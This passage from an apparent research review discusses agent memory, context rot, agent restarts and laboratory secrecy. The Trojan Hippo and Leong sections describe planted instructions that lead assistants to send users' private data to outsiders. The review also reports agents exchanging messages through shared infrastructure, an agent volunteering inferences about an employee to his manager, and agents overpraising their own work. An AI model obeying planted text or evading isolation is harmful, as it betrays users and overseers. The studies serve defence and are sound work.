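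Son and colleagues call this null result structural, meaning that the test's design more or less guaranteed it. Each question came with its own evidence and score, so nothing the agents learned on one question was supposed to help with another. The researchers also had to empty the store between conditions, because otherwise agents in a repeated run would find their own earlier answers. This left the store with only reasoning about other, mostly unrelated questions. In the six sets they checked, the store could have returned something for just 24% of the questions. When they looked only at questions where memory could act, the estimated effect was -0.012, but the interval, from -0.073 to +0.046, was too wide to show whether memory helped or hurt.

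The result applies best to a laboratory whose agents do separate, self-contained jobs, so it doesn't show that memory is useless in research. An agent that has to speed up a data-loading function gains little from knowing how another agent fixed a chart.

Two experiments on real code also found little benefit from a simpler kind of memory, a coding agent's file of standing instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a research review, reports that Gloaguen and colleagues found no improvement in task success from files that teams already used. The agents followed the instructions, and the files raised running costs by about 20%. Khatri compared two agents with and without such files in 288 runs across 17 tasks and ruled out effects larger than roughly 10 to 15 percentage points.

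A likely explanation is that the files mostly repeat what an agent can find for itself. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, also cited by Jarmak, examined 2,303 of them and found implementation details in 70% and descriptions of the software architecture in 68%. An agent can learn both by reading the code, but it can't learn there that somebody spent six weeks on an idea and abandoned it. These null results are therefore weak evidence about the value of negative results.

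### What a fair test of memory requires

Son and colleagues reached their result only after correcting four faults in their earlier work. Each fault had made memory look useful or made a small difference look reliable, and none was visible in the results table. They turned the corrections into four conditions that any memory ablation should meet.

A test of memory works only if the agent uses the memory. In earlier tests by Son and colleagues, the system wrote its reasoning to the memory store but never read it back, so neither the version "with" memory nor the one "without" it had a working memory. They recommend counting how often the agent uses each component and reporting the count alongside the results.

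Forgetting helps when repeated runs of a test have to be independent. When the researchers repeated one test, the memory store already held reasoning from previous runs on all 100 questions. On one set of questions, scores rose with every repeat in all six groups of runs they examined. On another set, emptying the store before the run lowered the score from 0.295 to 0.228.

A fair test of memory compares two versions of an agent that differ only in memory. On one set of multiple-choice questions, memory appeared to raise the score by 37 percentage points, but most of that gain came from a fault in the software that picks the chosen letter out of the model's answer. The researchers had fixed the fault in only one version, and when both used the same software, the gain was one point. Timing can also mislead. The version with memory always ran first, and a server outage wiped out the last 17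 questions of one later run without memory. If the researchers had pooled that run with the others, the confidence interval would have moved just above zero, making memory seem to help.

Finally, the effect has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs. When the researchers repeated one configuration on two sets of questions, the results varied by about 0.09 to 0.10 in either direction, more than any difference between systems they had planned to report. Once they emptied the memory store between runs, the variation fell to 0.014 or less.

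Some of the experiments that favour memory fail these tests. The bug-registry experiment changed the agents' stopping rules at the same time as their memory, and the gain from reading other teams' papers was smaller than the standard error of a single score.

Jarmak argues that any comparison between agents given a memory system's condensed notes and agents given nothing should include a third group, which gets the raw record of earlier work. If the raw record helps as much as the notes, earlier experience is useful but condensing it added nothing. The main comparison should cover only tasks for which a relevant record exists, with the full set reported separately. Otherwise most of the questions can't reveal an effect, as in the test by Son and colleagues.

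The third group would be especially informative for a secretive laboratory, which would hope that a page of notes is enough because a raw record contains far more. In the mathematics and physics chains described earlier, however, agents that searched raw records did better than agents with condensed notes.

### How a long history does harm

A model tends to use information less well as its context window fills. Researchers disagree about why. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of five models on four kinds of task. Performance fell as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the decline to the content of the added text. In its tests, 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not harm a small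 1.5-billion-parameter model, while a few sentences that contradicted the evidence eliminated most of its accuracy.

A result from one small model on a retrieval task can't overturn the earlier finding. But the competition effect is probably more relevant to a research agent, because its history is not neutral. After a month of tuning, its context might hold forty versions of the same settings file and a dozen results that later runs contradicted, and the agent has to pick out the current version or result each time it needs one.

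In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four leading open models hard questions that take many searches to answer. As the record of an attempt grew, the models increasingly gave up or gave answers they said they were unsure of, long before they reached their context limits. This happened even on questions that the same model answered correctly in at least four of five attempts, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Among attempts of similar length, the models were generally more likely to give up when more of the steps had made no progress.

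Telling the agent to keep trying barely helped while the discouraging record was still in its context window. On the hardest set of questions, two extra prompts to continue reduced the share of such failures for the model GLM-4.7 from 58.2% to 57.8%.

An agent with memory can also carry its earlier mistakes forward. Jarmak describes a study in which Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. When the instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once, performance fell by an average of 39%. The models guessed at missing details early, committed to their guesses, and often failed to change course when the real details arrived. A new agent that receives the complete, corrected instructions doesn't have to guess at those details. The simulated conversations didn't involve tools, though, and an agent that runs code will discover some of its wrong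 guesses when tests fail.

Outdated notes can be worse than no notes. In another experiment that Jarmak reviews, Weng and colleagues changed the inputs that helper functions accept in 17 small coding examples, then let models look up the old versions. One model wrote code incompatible with the new version in 15 of the 17 cases, and another did so in 13. Neither made this error when it saw only current code. With nothing to look up, they tended to fail, but without calling the outdated version. With the old code, the models made plausible errors instead of leaving obvious gaps, and a reviewer is less likely to catch those errors.

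Labels on stored text reduce contamination, but not enough. AAIF describes tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev in which a warning that stored text came from another agent cut one type of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. Regularly tidying the notes may not help. Jarmak cites a study by Zhang which found that memories get worse when a model keeps rewriting them, and recommends keeping the original record unchanged so that the laboratory can rebuild the notes from it. Keeping that record is good engineering, but it conflicts directly with the security case for deletion.

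An agent may review work better without the author's history. An Anthropic engineering post about building applications with Claude reports that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was mediocre. A separate evaluating agent was also lenient at first, but the developers found it much easier to make that agent sceptical than to make the agent that did the work self-critical. The post doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the evaluator's separate context and how much from its different instructions.

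### Shared notes and similar ideas

Notes might also make a group of agents less inventive. If twenty agents all read that small changes to the learning rate have worked best so far, most will probably propose another small change.

Shared notes can lower a laboratory's chance of trying the right approach. Suppose an agent that starts from scratch has a 20% chance of trying the approach that eventually works. If five such agents choose independently, the chance that at least one of them tries it is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. If a shared note leads all five to make the same choice, the chance stays at 20%. The 67% is optimistic because instances of one model tend to make similar choices even without notes. Jarmak makes the same point about repeated attempts in general.

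Direct evidence for this effect is thin. The nearest example comes from Anthropic, where a developer told agents designing web pages that "the best designs are museum quality" and found that the designs began to look alike, though this was an instruction rather than a record of earlier work. The same project also produced a counterexample. An agent designing a website for a Dutch art museum refined a dark, conventional page over nine rounds, then discarded it in the tenth and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors walk through. The agent had a history of nine similar attempts, but it had also been told to decide after every round whether to refine the design or abandon it.

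A laboratory that worries about convergence could have some agents propose ideas before they read the notes, then check the proposals against the list of failures. This would take very little extra effort, and the laboratory could keep the list.

### A clean restart or a summary

When an agent's history gets too long, developers can summarise it and let the same agent continue, or clear the context window and start a new agent with a handover file. Anthropic compared the two while building long-running coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tended to finish early with summaries because it wasn't starting fresh, so restarts became essential. However, restarts made the system more complicated and slower, and used more tokens.

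The problem had largely disappeared in the next model the developers tried, Claude Opus 4.5, so they dropped the restarts and ran the agent in one continuous session with automatic summaries. In a later post, Anthropic calls the restarts "dead weight". These are developers' accounts without published scores, but the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in its own model.

Xia and colleagues report numbers for a related comparison, but none of their methods fully restarts the agent. Even the method that deletes the most removes only old search results and keeps the agent's reasoning. The table gives average accuracy across three sets of questions and, for the hardest set, the average number of times the agent used a search tool.

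| What happened to the history | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Qwen3.5 tool uses | GLM-4.7 accuracy | GLM-4.7 tool uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent kept everything | 54.4% | 21.7 | 51.8% | 27.7 |
| The agent summarised it at a set length | 59.3% | 57.7 | 60.4% | 62.8 |
| The software deleted old search results at a set length | 60.3% | 40.8 | 59.5% | 46.3 |
| Sub-agents did parts of the search and returned summaries | 64.9% | 57.4 | 57.5% | 65.8 |

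Deleting old results worked about as well as summarising the history and took fewer searches. All three methods beat keeping everything, but they made the agents search for much longer, and Xia and colleagues attribute the gains to this extra exploration. With summaries, Qwen3.5 ran out of turns without answering on 38% of the hardest questions, compared with none when it kept its whole history.

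Separate attempts can sometimes work as well as a single attempt with a managed history. The researchers ran each question up to eight times from scratch, discarded attempts in which the model gave up or sounded unsure, and took the most common remaining answer. On the questions where models seldom gave up, this matched or beat the best of the other methods for the same number of searches. On the other two sets of questions, the best method of managing the history did better.

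It isn't clear how much of this applies to the newest models. Xia and colleagues left out closed models because the developers of those models usually encrypt the reasoning. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did 2.8% better on one of the same question sets when it could pass work to sub-agents with fresh context windows. That suggests short contexts still helped a model from early 2026 a little, though the sub-agents may also have helped by doing more work. None of these comparisons includes a model released since the summer. The tendency to finish early disappeared within one generation of Claude models, so a laboratory should test its current model before it builds a research system around restarts.

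Supporters of persistent agents can answer, as they did in the case of Carlini's compiler, that the restarts that helped were never complete, because each new agent received a handover file. Jarmak recommends a handover in three parts: the decisions that still hold and the open questions, the state of the code and the failures so far, and a short instruction on what to do next. Even then, Jarmak warns, a restart loses rejected alternatives and unwritten knowledge.

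Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps even more, storing a full log of each session outside the context window so that the software can fetch any part of it later. An agent can then work with a short context and still have access to everything it has done. The evidence on long histories therefore supports giving agents less to read at once, but not deleting the handover file and the log as well. The strictest kind of fresh instance requires that deletion, and none of these developers tried it.

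### Which research tasks lose most

How much research output forgetting costs depends partly on whether the task needs earlier results, how long a failed attempt takes, and whether the laboratory can easily check an answer. If checking is easy, the laboratory may start fresh agents until one succeeds.

Suppose a fresh agent has a 25% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and that reading notes for five minutes before each attempt would raise this to 50%. The laboratory then needs four attempts on average without notes and two with them. If an attempt takes six minutes, the problem takes 24 minutes without notes and 22 with them, so the notes hardly matter. If an attempt takes 15 hours, it takes 60 hours without notes and just over 30 with them. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which again favors the fresh agents.

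Retrying also requires a test for success, such as a timing script that measures whether a function runs faster. No script can determine which of four explanations for a surprising training result is right, so the laboratory would have to pay for further experiments or ask a researcher to judge.

The ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence so far, since nobody has measured all these tasks in one experiment.

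| Task | What earlier work would add | Time a repeated mistake wastes | Likely loss without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question from supplied documents | Almost nothing | Minutes | None to very small |
| Speeding up a function that has good tests | A few known bugs | Minutes | Small |
| Reviewing another agent's patch | Past faults in that code, but also the author's assumptions | Minutes to hours | Small, or a gain |
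| Finding out why a training run crashed | Causes of similar crashes | Hours | Moderate, though access to other teams' logs may matter more |
| Tuning a training method over three months | Every setting tried, and why it failed | A night or more | Large |
| Choosing the direction of a research programme | Years of results and a sense of which to trust | Weeks or months | Probably the largest, and unmeasured |

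Amazon's overnight experiments belong near the bottom of the table, and most bugs in the shared registry belong near the top. A task's position can change. A programming task moves up when it gets a better test suite, because agents can then retry it safely. A tuning task moves down if its experiments become ten times larger.

A long campaign also contains many short tasks. In the tuning project, one agent with the full list of results could choose each experiment, while fresh agents wrote the code and ran it from a one-page order, so most of the agents would need no memory. But an agent with only that page would probably have missed the gap in Amazon's purchase data. The agent choosing the experiments could spot such a gap only if somebody thought to include the relevant figures in its results.

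## How much secrecy a reset buys

When the laboratory deletes a fresh agent that ran an experiment from a one-page order, everything the agent learned is deleted with it. But the code, the scores and the record of which machines it used stay on the laboratory's systems because other people need them. How much secrecy a reset adds depends on how much of the agent's knowledge remains on those systems and who can read it.

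### What the agent leaves behind

In an invented example, the training team still starts a model on short passages and moves to longer ones, and a fresh agent has to find the best moment to switch. It writes a function that sorts the training text by length and adds it to the shared code. It starts three jobs and names each after its switching point so the researcher can tell them apart. The experiment tracker records every run's settings and scores, and plots three curves on a dashboard. The sorted text goes into a cache to save time on the next run. The agent posts the winning setting in the team's chat, reports to the agent that ordered the test, and disappears along with its notes.

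| Channel | What it carries | Whether discarding the agent closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | What it read, tried and concluded | Yes, if the laboratory deletes every copy |
| Shared code | The method itself, often with comments explaining it | No |
| Experiment trackers and dashboards | Settings and scores, including those of failed runs | No |
| Chat and document search | Results, plans and the reasons for them | No, a new agent can search them on its first day |
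| Job names, logs and compute use | What is running, when, and on how many machines | No |
| Shared caches | Processed data and saved answers from earlier work | No, unless the cache belongs to that agent alone |
| The coordinating agent | Every order and every result in a project | No, the laboratory has to reset the coordinator as well |
| Models trained on internal data | Traces of code, documents and earlier agents' transcripts | No, every new instance starts with them |

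The experiment tracker may be the most serious of these. A persistent agent's notes are valuable to a thief largely because they record what failed, and the tracker records that too, usually for every project. RAND's summary of the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists experimental systems among the places where insights reside. If every team can open the tracker, deleting the agents' notes removes the explanations but leaves most of the results.

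The pattern of work is harder to disguise than job names. Three jobs of equal size that start together look like a comparison whatever their names are. A cache can reveal earlier work even to an agent that can't browse it. If an agent on another team asks for the same text sorted by length and gets it in seconds instead of an hour, it can tell that somebody has already sorted it.

Training on internal data works more slowly but is harder to undo, because removing one fact from a model's weights is much more difficult than deleting a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe two other dangers. An attacker who plants text in the training data might get a later model to reveal insights in response to a trigger, and someone who steals the weights can work out some of the methods used to produce them.

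Agents may also find channels that nobody planned. METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages through shared infrastructure.

A laboratory can restrict the channels that a reset leaves open by changing who may read them, though this has drawbacks. The same restrictions would work on a persistent agent.

### What a store of notes gives away

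The more readily stored notes leak, the more secrecy a reset gains by closing the first channel. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random codes in 500 long chat histories and had an assistant store them. They questioned the assistant as an outsider might, to see whether it would repeat the codes, and also asked it ordinary questions that depended on the history. They tested two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, both small by current standards.

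| What the assistant stored | Codes recovered, Gemma | Useful answers, Gemma | Codes recovered, GPT-4o-mini | Useful answers, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages, word for word | 73% | 57% | 70% | 59% |
| Key facts only | 29% | 52% | 28% | 54% |
| One sentence per session | 27% | 50% | 2% | 52% |

Storing only key facts cut the leaks by about 60% and lowered usefulness by about five points. With word-for-word storage, looking up more of the history helped the owner and the thief about equally. When Gemma fetched six pieces of history instead of one, its useful answers rose from 46% to 66%, and the share of codes it leaked rose from 47% to about 90%. With key facts, fetching more pieces made no difference to the leaks, because most of the codes had not been stored.

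These figures look encouraging for a laboratory that wants to keep notes but make them safer, but the 60% is a better guide to leaked passwords than to leaked insights. A summary of key facts naturally leaves out a random code. A good summary would keep "Train on short passages first", because it is brief, meaningful and probably the most important fact in the agent's history. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their test counts only exact copies, whereas people can paraphrase a real secret.

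The deletion results matter more for resets. When the researchers deleted only the original messages, the assistant still revealed about a fifth of the codes from its summaries, roughly as many as without the deletion. No codes leaked when the researchers rewrote the summaries from the cleaned messages, emptied the summaries, or blacked out the code everywhere. Those tests used only 50 histories, so the true leak rate could still be a few percent, and the researchers didn't check caches.

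A fresh instance that leaves nothing behind has no summaries to clean. But the restarts that developers have found useful all kept a handover file, which is a summary of this kind. A laboratory that deletes the agent's context window but keeps the handover file still has a summary of what the window contained.

### Instructions that survive between sessions

An attacker can also plant instructions in an agent's memory. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied an email assistant that reads a message from an outsider, saves a hidden instruction from it, and later sends the user's private information to that outsider. The researchers let 100 harmless sessions pass before the user raised a sensitive subject. The attack still worked in 80% to 100% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and in 15% to 85% against GPT-5-mini.

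The researchers also ran the assistant with no memory, which is the closest thing to a reset in these studies. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a searchable record of past conversations as the memory. Usefulness is the average success rate across seven kinds of harmless task.

| Arrangement | Attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Memory with no defence | 85% | 99% |
| Shorter stored passages | 30% | 89% |
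| Memory of the user's own messages only | 5% | 89% |
| No saving in any session that reads email | 5% | 71% |
| No sending after contact with email or with notes derived from it | 0% | 71% |
| No memory | 5% | 18% |

Removing the memory protected the user well, but saving only what the user had typed also did, and it reduced performance far less. The 18% figure overstates what a research laboratory would lose, because the researchers chose the tasks to represent an assistant with memory, and several of them are impossible without it. Averages also hide some losses, since the ban on sending did not affect most tasks but made it impossible to read a message and then reply to it.

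That ban works like the high-water mark on the ADEPT-50 computer, except that the labels track untrusted material instead of secrets. A research laboratory could apply the same rule to notes. An agent that had read a web page could still write to its project's memory, but no agent that used those notes could contact the outside world. This would stop the theft, but the bad instruction could still spoil experiments inside the laboratory.

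The attack still worked on the assistant without memory 5% of the time, possibly because the outsider's message was still in the inbox, where an agent with no memory could read it again. There were only four test cases for each of five subjects, so the 5% may be one successful attack.

A second study, Leong's *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (2026), found a clearer case of an attack that moved to another route. Leong planted an instruction in a company's document store and tested whether agents would save it and act on it several sessions later. Across nine open models, the attack succeeded 88.6% of the time. Four kinds of filter made no difference, and explicit security rules in the agent's instructions only lowered the rate to 77.8%. Preventing the agent from reading the contents of its saved notes stopped the attack every time on eight of the nine models. The agents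 still finished all their harmless tasks, which evidently didn't depend on the notes.

On the ninth model, QwQ-32B, the same defence raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 100%. With its notes available, the model recalled the planted rule, drafted the message and declined to send it. Without them, it searched the document store, found the original text and followed it. Leong suggests that the model treated its own note as advice and the company document as an order.

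A result from one model doesn't establish how common this reversal is, but it is still a fair warning about resets, because they create the same conditions. A reset erases the agent's notes but leaves the documents in place, so the next instance reads them with no record of the earlier doubts. A laboratory that relies on fresh instances therefore has to clean the documents as well.

Leong deliberately chose models that were easy to attack, so 88.6% isn't a typical rate. In an earlier round, 11 of 18 open models carried out the attack every time. Two Anthropic models each resisted all 100 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to save the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved a security warning about it instead, then read the warning in the later session and refused to act. Memory helped Haiku here, since a fresh instance would have had to notice the trick again.

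### Working out a secret from harmless pieces

Someone can deduce a secret through mosaic inference without stealing anything or planting an instruction. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes inference, where a single answer is enough to deduce a secret, from composition, where it takes two or more answers together. A reset can't prevent inference if the agent has read all the pieces during its task. For example, one agent produced the storage forecast that mentioned "the filtering passes" during a single job.

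*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines agents that make such connections between the results of different tools. In one example, an agent combines an employee's search about whether non-compete agreements are valid with other traces of the employee's activity. It infers that the employee may be hoping to join a competitor, and includes this unrequested conclusion in a report to the employee's manager. The paper suggests that training could be responsible, because developers reward models for complete and helpful answers. The laboratory would delete such an agent only after the report had gone out.

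An agent can also leak private information piece by piece through its web searches. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,001 chains of questions, most of which required an agent to use both a company's private documents and the web. A second model saw only the agent's web searches from one task and tried to infer private facts from them. In the paper's example, the agent searches twice for a grocery company's online growth in 2020, then searches for the year in which an unrelated figure stood at 15%. The second model can guess that 15% was the answer to the earlier question and that the agent found it in the company's files.

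The researchers tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before and after two kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Web searches per task | Tasks solved | Runs that leaked a private fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| To solve tasks | 7.4 | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| To solve tasks and protect private facts | 5.1 | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Every run covered a single task, so these leaks came from agents with no earlier work to remember. Even if a laboratory discarded each agent as soon as it finished, the search service's operator would still have the list of queries.

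Training the model only to solve tasks made it search more and leak more. But the model with privacy training also searched more than the original and leaked far less, so the number of searches can't fully explain the leaks. The privacy-trained model worded its searches differently, naming the company in 16.8% of them, compared with 42.9% for the original. Telling the original model to be careful reduced its leaks only to 25.5%. Privacy training did less to hide the subject of the work, which the observer could still identify in 24.2% of runs. That would matter to a laboratory whose research directions are secret.

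Gurung and colleagues also tested whether checking each batch of searches separately is enough. When the training penalised a batch only for what it revealed alone, 15.1% of runs leaked. Adding a penalty for what the batch revealed in combination with earlier ones reduced this to 6.5%. A laboratory that inspects each fresh agent's output in isolation would miss leaks that appear only when outputs are combined.

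A stronger observer may also infer more from the same pieces. On 100 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 found leaks in 52.0% of the untrained model's runs, compared with 38.3% for the smaller model that the researchers normally used. Each observer graded its own guesses, so some of the gap may come from Opus grading more generously. If the difference is real, search logs that are harmless today could reveal more to a better model next year, and deleting the agents would not have removed those logs.

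Someone who can question every agent can still piece together a secret divided among them. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this in 119 scenarios in which each agent held one harmless table. One table might match customer numbers to names, another might match them to purchases, and a third might list insurance claims. Together they could show that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was buying heart-monitoring equipment. An attacking agent questioned the others in turn. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, agents using Qwen3-32B protected the secret in 31% of cases, those using Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34%, and those using GPT-5 in about 70%.

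These figures are close to a worst case because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask. An outsider would have to find out which tables mattered, though an employee or an agent that coordinates the others might already know.

The better defences in this study used memory, which weakens the case for resets. GPT-5 protected the secret in 75.9% of cases when it was told which combinations were sensitive, and in 92.1% when it could also see earlier questions. With both, it still answered about 64% of harmless requests. Qwen3-32B, however, did slightly worse with the history. In another defence, the agents pooled their histories and refused to answer if any one of them objected. This protected 86% to 90% of secrets, and the agents still answered 66% to 70% of harmless requests.

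If someone asks one instance about the machine schedule and a fresh instance about storage bills the next day, the second instance has no record of the first question. The laboratory can keep a log of questions outside the agents and show each new instance the relevant part. But somebody has to protect that log too, since it records who asked what.

Groups of agents are much less dangerous when they don't know that they hold different pieces. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tests groups on problems where the members share some facts and each also has facts that only it has seen. No member can find the right answer alone, although a single agent with all the facts can. The groups often fail to pool what they know. *Consilience* (2026), which describes a set of 65 such problems, reports that more agents or more rounds of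 discussion don't guarantee better reasoning. Psychologists have found the same weakness in people, who spend most of a meeting on facts that everybody already knows.

Agents in separate compartments probably won't stumble on a secret just by talking to each other, but they are equally likely to miss a useful connection between two teams' results. The larger risk to secrecy is a single reader with all the pieces of a secret, such as an agent with broad scope or a thief with a copy of the tracker.

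### The number of pieces

None of these experiments varied only the number of pieces. Simple arithmetic suggests that using more pieces can either increase or reduce secrecy.

If an attacker needs $m$ pieces and has an independent chance $p$ of getting each one, the chance of getting them all is $p^m$. With $p = 0.8$, that is 64% for two pieces and about 33% for five, so splitting a secret into more pieces makes it safer from someone who has to ask for each one.

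An agent that simply collects information has more chances of finding a revealing combination as it retains more documents. Suppose a project has a hundred documents and ten tasks, each of which needs a different ten documents. A persistent agent that does every task and remembers what it read will have seen all 4,950 possible pairs of documents. Ten fresh agents will each have seen 45 pairs, for a total of 450, or about 9%. If every pair is equally likely to be the dangerous one, resetting removes about 91% of the opportunities for a single agent to connect the two documents.

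The best quantitative argument for resets against mosaic inference comes from *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), and it depends heavily on what the agents pass on. The paper considers agents that work one after another, each with secrets that the others can't see. Later outputs can still reveal earlier secrets, because each agent builds on what the last one wrote. The paper measures this leakage with mutual information, $I$, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

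A standard theorem puts a limit on such leaks. Let $S$ be the first agent's secret, $O_1$ its report and $O_2$ what the next agent writes. If the next agent has no information about $S$ except the report, then

$$I(S; O_2) \le I(S; O_1)$$

If the second agent sees only the first agent's report, it can't reveal more about the secret than the report already did. A laboratory that checks that report carefully therefore also limits what can leak through anything written later from the report alone. This limit doesn't hold if the second agent can also open the dashboard or search the chat, because it may combine a safe report with other clues and reveal much more than the report contained. The 91% figure doesn't hold either if a fresh agent can read a shared dashboard, because the agent then sees pieces from all ten tasks.

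### Which threats a reset reduces

Later theft of the notes is the threat that a reset reduces most directly. Suppose agents write $r$ pages of notes a day, the laboratory has kept them for $T$ days, and an intruder goes unnoticed for $d$ days. The intruder gets $r(T + d)$ pages from persistent agents and $rd$ pages from fresh ones, so persistent agents lose

$$\frac{r(T+d)}{rd} = 1 + \frac{T}{d}$$

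times as much. With six months of notes, or 180 days, and an intruder who stays for one day, the ratio is 181. If the intruder stays for 90 days, it is 3. A reset is therefore worth most to a laboratory that also catches intruders quickly.

Page count is a crude measure of the loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others stay valuable for years. Old notes on the short-lived insights are hardly worth stealing. An intruder who can also open the tracker and the code can still find much of what the laboratory deleted from the notes. Deletion mainly protects the explanations, the judgements about what to trust, and whatever the agents never wrote down anywhere else.

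Resetting agents that move between compartments also makes them accumulate secrets more slowly, as the calculation with ten compartments showed, but only if their reports don't carry the secrets onward. It also makes it harder for planted instructions to persist, provided the laboratory removes the source of the instructions as well as the notes.

A reset doesn't limit what an agent can access during a task. As the CamoLeak attack showed, letting the agent read less fixes that, and it doesn't require deleting anything.

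A compromised coordinator is worse, because it decides what the fresh agents do. It can divide a forbidden question between them so that each request looks ordinary, like the researcher who could get around the Chinese Wall with two agents. Resetting the agents helps hide the attack, because none of them sees a second request that might reveal it. The laboratory can start a new coordinator for every project, but each coordinator has to know how the parts fit together until its project ends.

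The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worried most about employees who talk, including staff whom spies recruit or pressure and researchers who say too much at a conference or over dinner. A researcher who supervises fifty fresh agents reads their reports every day, so she may know more about the project than any one of them did, and she still remembers the results after the laboratory deletes the agents.

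## Which channels competing laboratories would close

A laboratory can't erase what its human researchers remember, but it can decide which other channels to close. Giving jobs meaningless names would hardly slow research, while splitting up the shared code could slow every team. A company in a race will probably close a channel only if the secrecy protects more of its lead than it loses through slower research.

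### What a laboratory can afford

Suppose a laboratory is $L$ months ahead of whoever might steal its methods, and a serious leak would wipe out that lead. Closing a channel lowers the yearly chance of such a leak by $p$ and slows research by a share $d$. Over a year, the laboratory saves $pL$ months of its lead on average and makes $12d$ months less progress. Closing the channel pays when

$$pL > 12d$$

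If the laboratory has a six-month lead and cuts the chance of a leak by ten percentage points ($p = 0.1$), it saves 0.6 months a year and should accept a slowdown of up to 5%. With a four-month lead, the limit is about 3.3%.

The gap between openly downloadable models and the best closed ones is a rough guide to $L$. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI described some of these open models as only a few months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. That is one company's view of one skill, but it makes four months look more realistic than twelve for $L$. The lead over the nearest closed competitor may be even shorter than the lead over open models.

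A thief who steals one method will rarely gain a laboratory's whole lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is of little direct use without enough computing power, data and engineers, though the thief could sell it to someone who has them. But the buyer could use the recipe for several generations of models, so a single theft could do the laboratory more harm than a one-year calculation shows.

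Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. If closing a channel cuts the yearly chance of losing one such secret by ten percentage points, it saves an average of $10 million a year. For a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on research, that justifies a slowdown of only 0.1%. To justify a 5% slowdown, the channel would have to expose fifty such secrets. One team's notes are unlikely to contain that many, but the company's whole code base might. The channels most worth closing may therefore be the ones researchers use most.

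The calculation can mislead a laboratory that considers channels one at a time. Suppose a secret can leak through any of $k$ open channels, each with an independent yearly chance $c$. Closing one of them lowers the total chance of a leak by

$$c(1-c)^{k-1}$$

If there are five channels and each has a 30% chance of leaking the secret, closing the first lowers the total chance of a leak by only 7.2 percentage points, because the secret will probably get out through another channel. Closing the last one lowers it by 30 points. With a six-month lead, the first closure justifies a slowdown of 3.6% and the last justifies 15%. If each closure slows research by 5%, a laboratory that judges them separately will reject the first and never reach the last. Yet closing all five would justify a slowdown of about 42% and slow research by only about 25%.

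The 30% chance of a leak per channel is deliberately high. At 2%, the first closure is worth almost as much as the last. The laboratory also can't fully stop its staff from talking. If they have a 50% chance of leaking the secret anyway, closing any other channel is worth half as much. A laboratory that deletes its agents' notes but leaves the experiment tracker open to everyone is making only the first closure, which is the least valuable.

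### Losses that fall on other people

The theft of a research method can harm people who have no stake in the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods for improving a model after its main training are often cheap to use, so a small team could apply a stolen method to a public model. If the method made the model better at designing weapons, the company would bear only a small part of the damage.

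Let $H$ be the harm to everyone else, measured in months of the laboratory's progress so that it can be added to $L$. Society would want the channel closed when $p(L+H) > 12d$. With $L = 4$, $H = 8$ and $p = 0.1$, society would accept a slowdown of up to 10%, but the laboratory would accept only up to 3.3%. If closing the channel would slow the laboratory by between 3.3% and 10%, the laboratory would leave it open even though society would want it closed.

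$H$ can also be negative. If a stolen method only makes chatbots cheaper to run, much of what the company loses goes to competitors and their customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether to spread or restrict such general improvements, and they take no side. People also disagree about whether slower AI research harms society.

For the strictest protection, the gap between private and public interest could be very large. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish argued that companies had enough incentive to reach the third of RAND's five security levels, and a few perhaps the fourth, but not the fifth. Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that the fifth might take about a third of a company's budget. If that meant a third less research, $12d$ would be four months, and a laboratory with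 a four-month lead would break even only if the protection prevented a theft that was otherwise certain. His estimate was about weights and he called it poorly calibrated, but the true figure would have to be several times lower for the fifth level to be worthwhile to a laboratory at the values of $p$ and $L$ used here.

A laboratory has less reason to close a channel if its rival won't close it too. Suppose two laboratories compete for the same customers, and a third party might steal from either. Closing a channel slows a laboratory's research by 4%, or 0.48 months a year. With $p = 0.1$ and $L = 4$, it also saves each laboratory 0.40 months. The slowdown matters only if the other laboratory doesn't slow down too. The table gives one laboratory's gain or loss, in months, compared with leaving the channel open at both.

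| | Rival closes the channel | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory closes the channel | +0.40 | −0.08 |
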